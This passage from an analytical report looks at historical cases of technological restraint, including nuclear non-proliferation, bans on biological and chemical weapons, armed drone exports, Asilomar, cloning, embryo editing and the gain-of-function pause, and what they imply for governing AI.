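Some countries' abstention from nuclear power did not stop others from pursuing it, and China and India are each building ten or more reactors. A country can also reverse its decision to abstain. Of the places that AI Impacts listed as phasing out nuclear power, Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, while Belgium repealed its phase-out law the same month. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that AI's demand for electricity is now leading to attempts to fast-track new nuclear plants at the expense of safety and oversight.

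### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then expose them to the disease. This takes about two months, whereas in an ordinary trial researchers may wait many months or years for enough people to fall ill naturally. In 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated, Congress created a system of boards that review research on people. A board that approves a harmful trial is likely to be blamed, but it gets little credit for a discovery, so it has good reason to be cautious.

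During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people from 166 countries offered to take part in challenge trials, but none took place until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that such trials could have delivered vaccines two months earlier and saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion, a figure it calculated by spreading the total cost of the pandemic evenly over 25 months. The same method gives about 100,000 American lives saved, but comparing death rates before and after vaccination gives only 20,000. A study cited in Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimates that the trials could have saved between one and eight months.

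The two-month estimate looks optimistic, because it assumes researchers could have been ready by July 2020, when the ordinary trials began. They would first have had to grow the virus to a medical standard and find a safe dose, which AI Impacts says takes at least eight months. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so a challenge trial would have started in September at the earliest and finished in November, when the first ordinary trials reported their results. Heninger also describes a plan that would have saved six months by exposing volunteers directly to patients, but he calls that estimate very speculative.

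Challenge trials were delayed, not banned. Review boards have approved dozens of them, for diseases such as malaria, influenza and cholera. PharmaVoice reports that about 30 now begin each year, though they make up only 2% of trials for infectious diseases.

### Lessons from the three studies

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from Heninger's work. Scientists have the most influence while a field is young, because a few respected people can decide what is acceptable to study. Memorable disasters shape opinion for decades. Rules work better when the regulator does not share in the profits. Limits on using a technology also slow its improvement.

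The same review gives unclear incentives as the biggest reason to doubt the three cases. The benefits were worth hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars to society, but perhaps only about $10 billion to anyone in a position to act. Heninger thought Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by finishing two months sooner. The review calls this doubtful, because demand for vaccines was not changing quickly and the companies might have sold about as many doses anyway. AI companies can probably keep more of the value they create, so they should be more tempted to go ahead.

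### Genetically modified crops and CFCs

Genetically modified crops are a case that AI Impacts lists but has not investigated, and they are better documented elsewhere. The European Union stopped approving new ones in 1998 and resumed in 2004. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay. Since 2015 member states have been free to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain, but Europe imports millions of tonnes of modified soya every year to feed animals.

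Europe has thus confined the technology instead of rejecting it. Public fear about health and the environment was a major reason, especially after mad cow disease had badly damaged trust in food regulators, but the rules also shielded European farmers from American competitors. Europe lost fairly little by refusing the crops, because shoppers saw few benefits in them. Even so, farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina planted them on a huge scale for more than twenty years without forcing Europe to follow, so competition does not always compel adoption in the way Dafoe describes.

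Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty first required them to halve production of CFCs. Later amendments ended production almost entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. The treaty also limited trade with countries outside it and led to a fund that helped poorer members comply. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

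Substitutes made the CFC ban much easier, because companies could go on selling refrigerators and the gases to fill them. This makes the ban a weaker test of whether a strong incentive can be resisted. But the prospect of regulation helped bring about the substitutes. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, cut back its search for them around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when rules looked likely again. Enforcement was also easier because scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that somebody was making one of the banned gases again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

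### Ottoman printing and Japanese guns

Both sides cite two older cases, and historians now doubt the usual version of each. Suleyman and Bhaskar treat the Ottoman restrictions on printing as failed containment because presses eventually arrived. A supporter of restraint could reply that the restrictions worked for nearly two and a half centuries. In the traditional account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s, Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and no Muslim ran a press in the empire until İbrahim Müteferrika published his first book in 1729.

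The historian Kathryn Schwartz argued in 2017 that nobody has produced either decree banning printing and that the story of the ban goes back to European writers. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Istanbul in the 1490s, and Armenians and Greeks later set up presses there too. Weak demand, the difficulty of setting Arabic script in type and a good supply of handwritten books may explain much of the delay. Müteferrika published only 17 titles and did not start a boom. The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argue instead that the sultans feared printing would weaken the religious authorities who helped to legitimise their rule. On their view, the sultans did hold printing back, though mostly to protect themselves. *Technically Lost* adds that a block-printing industry flourished in the Middle East from the ninth to the fourteenth century and disappeared before any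 Ottoman ban.

The Tokugawa government in Japan licensed gunmakers and restricted gun ownership but never banned guns outright. Regional lords kept stocks of them, and the historian David Howell showed in 2009 that they were common in villages, where farmers used them against animals that ate the crops. Yet Maas lists a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, and Dafoe uses a similar account to argue that restraint lasts only until a stronger rival arrives. Noel Perrin made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979).

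Japanese guns changed little in two centuries, but nobody had much reason to improve them, because the country had almost no wars after the government crushed the Shimabara rebellion in 1638. The case is better evidence that a weapon can stagnate when rivalry disappears than that a state can give one up while its rivals are arming.

### Why the cases give no success rate

The collections may miss many cases of restraint. Maas points out that a weapon or machine that nobody built tends to be remembered only in obscure footnotes, and that later observers often assume it would never have worked.

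These lists may also contain too many cases, because the researchers went looking for successes. A list of resisted technologies cannot include those that people tried and failed to resist. Lists written to persuade are even looser. Morrison (2025), for example, lists human cloning alongside London's electric taxis, which appeared in 1897 and did not return until 2019. Those taxis were heavy, and their batteries were expensive to maintain. Maas similarly lists American electric cars, which he says declined because drivers found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. But batteries then stored only a tiny fraction of the energy in the same weight of petrol, and by 1912 an electric roadster cost about $1,750, while a petrol car could be bought for $650. Whether taste or performance mattered more, nobody gave up electric cars for fear of harm, so they are not a case of restraint.

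To calculate how often people have held a technology back, we would need to know how many technologies were tempting, feasible and widely feared, and nobody has counted them. Suppose that a quarter of Maas's 160 candidates, or 40, are genuine cases of holding back. If 4,000 technologies were tempting, feasible and widely feared, the success rate would be 1%, and if there were only 400, it would be 10%. If three out of four genuine cases also left no record, there would be 160 genuine cases in total, and the rates would rise to 4% and 40%. We cannot determine from the collections which of these figures is closest.

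A fairer test would choose the technologies before anyone knew the outcome. A researcher could, for instance, list every technology that a national campaign was trying to stop in 1975 and then find out what became of each. Germany's reactor closures and the CFC ban are enough to refute the claim that incentives always overcome attempts to stop a technology. But until someone does this test, the collections of past cases cannot be used to estimate the odds of holding back AI or an engineered virus.

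## Weapons that spread less than expected

Weapons are the hardest test of restraint, because a state that gives one up may face a rival that keeps it. Scholars have counted the states that considered or attempted a nuclear bomb as well as those that built one, which partly makes up for the lack of a success rate.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he qualified the forecast with "unless we are successful". That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial ban, which allowed only underground tests.

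Nine states have nuclear weapons, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026). China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them since 1963, and no other state has done so since North Korea's first test in 2006. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that military stockpiles nonetheless grew by roughly 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, to about 9,745.

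Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. (Another summary of Bleek's dataset gives 16 programmes.) South Africa is the only one of the ten to have given up its weapons. It built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up weapons, but these were Soviet ones left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

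About a third of the countries that explored nuclear weapons eventually got them. Among the 17 that launched a programme, 10 succeeded, or 59%. Most of the countries that gave up did so before they had committed much money.

### Why so few states built the bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the fissile kind, and weapons designers usually want about 90%. An enrichment plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it through thousands of centrifuges, each of which raises the proportion of uranium-235 slightly. The alternative is plutonium, which a reactor makes from some of its uranium and a second plant separates chemically from intensely radioactive waste.

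Such plants are expensive and take years to build, which puts the bomb beyond the reach of terrorist groups and most poor states. But the scarcity of fissile material can't explain why Japan and Germany have no bomb. Thirty-one countries had the technical capacity to make nuclear weapons at some time between 1939 and 2012 (a different list from Bleek's, despite the same total), and 21 of them never did. Some countries also got around the controls on equipment. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

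Some countries have less need for nuclear weapons because an ally promises to defend them with its own. South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. The United States threatened to withdraw support, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium. The guarantee mattered partly because the United States could withdraw it, but South Koreans also have to keep believing in it. A survey listed in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) found that a majority of South Koreans now want nuclear weapons, amid concerns about American defence.

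The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is a bargain between the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 and everyone else. The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but many had no plans for a bomb, so the small number of nuclear states does not show how much the treaty achieved. Its clearest contribution is to reassure governments, because a government that can see that its neighbour's uranium is still in civilian use has less reason to start its own weapons programme.

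Inspection has also failed at times. Iraq, an NPT member, ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed it, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but members can choose whether to accept it.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argued that the threat of sanctions has deterred countries from seeking nuclear weapons. Counting only the countries that suffered sanctions, such as North Korea and Pakistan, misses this effect and makes sanctions look ineffective. The United States passed laws in the late 1970s that required it to cut off aid to countries seeking the bomb. Miller found that the countries that have sought it since then mostly had few economic or military ties to America, and so little to lose. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) points out that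 even resistant states sometimes yield, as Iran did in its 2015 agreement with six world powers. The United States left that agreement in 2018.

Finally, many governments did not want the bomb very much. Sweden studied one for about two decades and dropped the idea in the 1960s, partly because its armed forces preferred to spend the money on aircraft and other conventional weapons. A country that never wanted a weapon has not shown restraint by going without it, but its lack of interest weakens the argument from rivalry, which depends on every state wanting a powerful weapon if it could build one.

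These explanations depend on one another. Because fissile material takes years to make, other governments usually have time to notice a programme and then offer a security guarantee or threaten sanctions.

### States that went ahead anyway

A sceptic could argue from the same history that the NPT and sanctions stopped only states that were not determined to build a bomb. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite poverty and sanctions. It now has about 60 warheads, three times as many as in 2022, according to an estimate in UNIAN's *Одна з країн Близького Сходу може розпочати розробку ядерної зброї*.

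It is hard to say which states were determined without looking at whether they succeeded. Iraq spent heavily on its programme for a decade and failed because of Israel's bombing of its reactor in 1981, the Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Libya bought centrifuges from Khan's network but surrendered them in 2003, after American and British negotiators confronted it with evidence. Those cases show that outsiders can stop a determined state, though in Iraq it took a war. The sceptic is right that the treaty alone could not have stopped either state.

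Civilian nuclear technology can also help a state towards a bomb. *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which examines more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, finds that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. Some of them may have asked for help because they already wanted a bomb, which would exaggerate the effect. Under a new agreement with the United States, Saudi Arabia could at first enrich uranium to less than 5% and later, after a further study and written consent, to 20%. UNIAN, citing the Washington Post, reports that the deal does not oblige the kingdom to accept the Additional Protocol. The Saudi energy minister says the programme will be peaceful.

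### The treaty in 2026

In May 2026 the NPT's members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document at their review conference. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime".

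The draft had also lost its expressions of concern about North Korea and its direct call for talks to replace New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) gives a narrower explanation. The last three conferences all deadlocked over a single regional issue, and Goodman thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. Members still expressed general support for the treaty, and their obligations continue without a final document. But Khotcholava finds that they were still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026).

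Iran is the more immediate danger. Its parliament has ten proposals before it to leave the NPT, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. A member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A parliamentary committee chairman said in November that parliament could pass a withdrawal law very quickly once the leadership decided to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. The official policy against building a bomb has not changed, but Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate among Iran's leaders and the public. Supporters of a bomb can argue that the United States attacked Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, but has not attacked North Korea, which has dozens.

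Other countries want nuclear protection without building their own weapons. Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed a defence pact with Pakistan in August 2026, and eight European countries have agreed to discuss a larger role for French nuclear weapons. An analyst at the think tank RAND, quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *非核国家转寻“核租赁”庇护 全球核威慑走向多极化*, thinks that such guarantees may discourage national programmes, but that countries that come to doubt them may build their own weapons. A SIPRI researcher told DW that nuclear policy has also changed drastically in Finland and Sweden since they joined NATO. Kennedy's forecast was wrong for the 1970s, but it could still come closer to the truth if several of these governments lost confidence in these guarantees at once.

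### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks over the next few years. A government review had found the weapons slow, dependent on the weather and of little use to a country that already had nuclear bombs. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, also argued that it was not in America's interest to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. The United States did show restraint, but it did not give up much military power by doing so.

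The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any one of five countries can veto action. The Soviet Union was one of the five, and Russia now holds its seat.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise for more than a decade. Western governments learned the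 scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. That mistake made the Soviet programme seem necessary to the people running it, and inspections might have corrected it. The ban did not stop a superpower that wanted the weapons and had somewhere to hide the work, but it did force the programme into secrecy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that this secrecy slowed the work at Stepnogorsk.

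Members negotiated over an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said that inspectors would not catch determined cheats but might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, and it is especially severe in biology because so much equipment is dual-use. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes. Nobody can say with confidence how many others exist, so the small number of known programmes is weak evidence that the ban works.

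### Chemical weapons: inspectors and violations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members must declare their stocks and destroy them under supervision, and inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories. By July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last munitions, members had eliminated all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Many members' armies saw little use for the weapons, since a well-equipped opponent can put on masks and protective suits. But Russia and the United States had kept large stocks for decades, so giving them up was still a considerable concession.

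The worst violation of the norm in recent decades took place in Syria. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria was not then a member of the convention, although it had accepted a 1925 ban on using such weapons in war. Under threat of American air strikes, it joined and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017 and had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

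The Syrian government had hidden part of its stock from inspectors, and nobody can confiscate all chlorine, because water companies use it to disinfect supplies. But inspection made Syria's violations easier to establish than those in Sverdlovsk, where the Soviet explanation persisted for years. The OPCW could not punish Syria, because Russia used its Security Council veto to protect its ally.

### Armed drones

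Armed drones, by contrast, spread even though the United States restricted its exports. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement from 1987, the United States treated large drones much like cruise missiles and refused most requests for them. For years it sold armed drones only to Britain. China, which is not a member of the regime, sold them to Jordan and the United Arab Emirates after the United States had turned those countries down.

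Turkey, which could not buy armed American drones either, built its own. More than 30 countries have ordered its Bayraktar TB2, which is too light to fall under the strictest export limits. In 2020, after Azerbaijan flew the TB2 in its war with Armenia, Canada stopped supplying the drone's targeting camera, but Turkey switched to one made at home. The same year, the United States loosened its own export policy, partly because it was losing sales to China. Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and found that China's entry into the market had helped the drones spread, especially to non-democracies.

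American restraint in exporting large drones may have delayed their spread by a few years. It failed because several other countries could make an adequate substitute and wanted to sell it. Small drones have since become even cheaper, and soldiers in Ukraine assemble them from commercial parts for a few hundred dollars. Export rules for large aircraft were not designed to prevent this.

### Why some weapons are hard to adopt or copy

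Horowitz offers a more general explanation in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on two costs:

- **Financial intensity:** how much each unit costs, and whether civilian industry already makes something similar.
- **Organisational capital:** how far an armed force must change its training, career paths and ideas about its main task.

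An innovation spreads slowly if it requires both a lot of money and major reorganisation. Horowitz's example is the aircraft carrier, since a navy needs the ship, the aircraft and decades of practice. Nuclear weapons require a great deal of money but less reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing but requires a group to accept new methods, so young groups adopted it more readily than the Provisional IRA, which had an established way of fighting. States that cannot afford an innovation may find an ally who has it, which fits the American guarantees. The theory is better at predicting who can adopt a weapon than who will want to, and it would not have predicted that Japan would go without nuclear weapons.

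Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that, contrary to common belief, countries behind in military technology cannot catch up cheaply by reverse engineering and spying. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships within a few years because it could apply much of its civilian industry's existing knowledge. Modern weapons have far more parts that must work together. An American fighter of the late 1950s ran on about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 needs more than five million. China obtained a good deal of information about American stealth fighters but struggled for years to build a comparable engine, because the manufacturer's workers had skills that the stolen files did not contain.

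China has since improved its engines and shown new stealth aircraft, so the barrier only delayed it, perhaps by two decades. Countries that are behind can also avoid the barrier by building simpler weapons. In 2016 the same two scholars argued that drone warfare would spread less easily than people expected, because advanced drones need satellites, secure communications and trained crews. That is still true of the most advanced drones, but many armies were content with cheaper ones.

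### Comparing the four cases

| Weapon | Chokepoint | Visibility to outsiders | Suppliers | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Enriched uranium or plutonium | High for tests and reactors, lower for centrifuges | Few, and most coordinate their exports | Power stations, which usually need uranium far below weapons grade |
| Biological | Practical skill | Low | Many | Medicine and farming, with much the same equipment |
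| Chemical | Some ingredients of nerve agents | Fairly high where inspectors have access | Many | A huge industry, including chlorine |
| Armed drones | None that one group of countries controls | High in use, low for small workshops | Many, competing for sales | Photography, farming and delivery |

Chemicals are at least as common in industry as drones, yet chemical weapons have spread less, so civilian use alone does not determine whether a weapon spreads. Military value seems to matter as much as any other factor in the table. Armies gave up chemical weapons they thought they could do without, and bought drones that won battles. Nuclear weapons are the exception. They are extremely valuable but still rare, and they also have the best chokepoint. Four cases are too few to separate these causes.

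Analysts have compared AI with all four. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues compare advanced chips to uranium because chips are physical, few companies can make them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. The comparison is imperfect. Ordinary businesses use the same chips, and better methods keep reducing the number a developer needs, while no comparable improvement has reduced the uranium needed for a bomb.

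AI weapons resemble biological weapons in that compliance with an agreement is hard to verify. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that a weapon controlled by AI may look the same from outside as one controlled by a person, and that its owner can change the software after an inspection. Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024) study the OPCW, the IAEA and the Biological Weapons Convention as possible models for AI agreements and stress the need for verification. The example of chemical weapons is encouraging in one respect, since inspectors can work inside a large commercial industry without closing it down.

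Horowitz has argued since 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like any single weapon. He expects military uses that resemble commercial products to spread quickly, as drones did, and those that need specialised data and very large amounts of computing to stay with a few rich states for longer. A frontier model belongs to the second group while its developer keeps the weights private, and moves towards the first when the developer publishes them. Biological weapons are the only one of the four types that is nearly as easy to copy as a model's weights, because a laboratory can grow more of a microbe from a single sample.

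## Biological research that was paused, banned or avoided

Scientists and governments have held back several kinds of civilian biological research since the 1970s, some for months and others for decades. They did so even though microbes are easy to copy, which might make restraint seem unlikely.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put such molecules into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied them every time it divided. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear at the time that a strain carrying the wrong genes might spread cancer to people.

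Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed a risky experiment of his own, led a National Academy of Sciences committee that met in April 1974. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, the committee recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an international conference, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The moratorium began that July and covered experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. It had no legal force, but no laboratory is known to have broken it.

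In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. They ruled out a few experiments and required sealed laboratories, and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, for the riskiest work they permitted. NIH turned these rules into guidelines in June 1976. An institution that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants, while companies followed them voluntarily.

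The best-known breach of the NIH guidelines came during a race to copy the insulin gene. In early 1977 a team in San Francisco used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with a permitted one. Experiments elsewhere continued without making anyone ill. NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

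The guidelines are still in force, but they are much weaker than they were. In August, NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and require less paperwork for low-risk research. Like the guidelines, the draft policy would apply only to institutions that NIH supports, according to the agency's comparison of the two texts.

Some people see Asilomar as a model of restraint, and others think it mainly cleared the way for an industry. A good deal of evidence supports the second reading. The organisers worked in the field and wanted it to continue. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) predicted that the techniques would revolutionise molecular biology and have significant practical uses. The agenda left out deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering people. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's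 method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and American regulators approved insulin made by its bacteria in 1982. The guidelines also helped persuade Congress that it did not need to pass a law.

Still, researchers showed restraint during the seven-month moratorium by giving up experiments they could and wanted to do, even though a rival might have taken the credit. This is good evidence that competing scientists can stop together for a short time, but we can infer little from it about whether they would give up a lucrative technology.

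### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Its researchers had removed the nucleus from a sheep's egg, fused the egg with an udder cell from another sheep, and implanted the embryo in a surrogate mother. The 277 eggs they fused this way produced one lamb.

Governments reacted quickly. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within weeks, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in January 1998. Dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a child. The United States has no federal ban, because Congress could not agree whether to outlaw cloning embryos for research as well.

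The same disagreement prevented a worldwide treaty. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, which called on states to prohibit all human cloning incompatible with human dignity. Britain and China voted against it because they wanted to allow research on cloned embryos, although they too opposed cloning to make babies.

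A few people claimed to have defied the bans. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian sect, announced in December 2002 that a cloned girl had been born, but it never presented the girl or a DNA test. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, also announced attempts but never proved that any had succeeded. Almost thirty years after Dolly, there is no confirmed birth of a cloned human.

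Cloning a person would probably be possible by now. In 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2018 Chinese scientists reported the birth of two cloned monkeys after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogates. But a similar success rate in people would mean many failed pregnancies for each birth, and perhaps some very sick children.

Probably few people wanted clones of themselves or their relatives. Most infertile couples could already use donated eggs or sperm, and since 1992 doctors have been able to inject a single sperm into an egg, which lets many infertile men become fathers. Cloning would give a couple a child who was the genetic twin of one of them. Some pet owners pay about $50,000 for a cloned dog, so a clinic might find a few grieving parents willing to pay much more to clone a child who had died. Its doctors would risk prison in most rich countries.

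Cloning is therefore a weak test of whether people can resist a strong incentive. The bans may still have mattered, because they kept reputable researchers away from a technique that might have attracted more customers if it had been made safer. We can't tell how much people avoided cloning because of the law and how much because they weren't interested.

### Heritable genome editing

Editing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm changes every generation that follows, unlike the approved CRISPR medicine Casgevy, which alters only the patient's blood cells. Parents have more reason to want heritable editing than cloning, since it could remove a disease from their family or, one day, give a child traits they prefer.

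In March 2015, amid rumours that human embryos had been edited, groups of scientists writing in *Nature* and *Science* called for caution. The following month a team in Guangzhou published the first experiment in editing human embryos, using ones that could not have developed into babies. In December an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to its use.

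He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited human embryos anyway, to make them resistant to HIV. He announced the birth of twin girls from these embryos in November 2018, and a third child followed in 2019. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and the case led to new calls for an international moratorium, as BioNews' *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes* recounts. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

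A norm among scientists thus failed to stop one determined researcher with a laboratory and a cooperative clinic. The three gene-edited children pose no threat to anyone else, however, and the restraint continued after their births. No further births of edited children have been confirmed.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They repeated the call that November, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Many of their members develop gene therapies for existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their business, so one industry's interest in profit supports restraint in another.

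Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give three reasons for waiting at least ten years: little medical need, unproven safety, and unsettled questions of ethics and governance. The first matters most for judging demand, because couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and implant a healthy one, so few need editing. This argument is weaker against editing many genetic variants that each have a small effect, such as those that influence heart disease, because no couple has enough embryos to select for all of them. One safety problem is mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit, so a test on a few cells may be misleading.

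Three American start-ups nevertheless set out to edit embryos, in what Undark (2026) calls an accelerating commercial push. Two have since closed, Bootstrap Bio in late 2025 and Manhattan Genomics in March 2026. The Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict, so they are not examples of restraint.

The third company is Preventive, whose backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It cannot lawfully run a trial of heritable editing in the United States, because Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such trials since 2015. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* reports that the company is looking for a place to work abroad, possibly the United Arab Emirates. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it is still doing preclinical research. *Start-ups reignite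 debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) reports that in late 2025 neither Preventive nor Manhattan Genomics had disclosed which diseases it would target.

The science has also advanced. In 2026 a group at Columbia University described using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, on human embryos. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* quotes the group's view that clinical use "remains premature". In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, the stem cell biologist Knoepfler (2026) calls the work exciting but wants a temporary moratorium on heritable editing.

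At the end of 2026 there is still no worldwide ban on heritable editing. About 30 European states have joined a treaty that forbids it, and China and many other countries prohibit it by law. These laws make an attempt harder, but one country that permits the procedure is enough, because parents can travel to a clinic there.

### Gain-of-function research

In 2014, with the dispute over ferret-transmissible H5N1 still recent, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the Obama administration paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them.

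NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. Under the framework that replaced it, a government panel reviewed proposals for research that might create an especially dangerous pathogen before the health department funded them. The panel saw only a few projects in its first years, because the funding agency decided which ones to refer.

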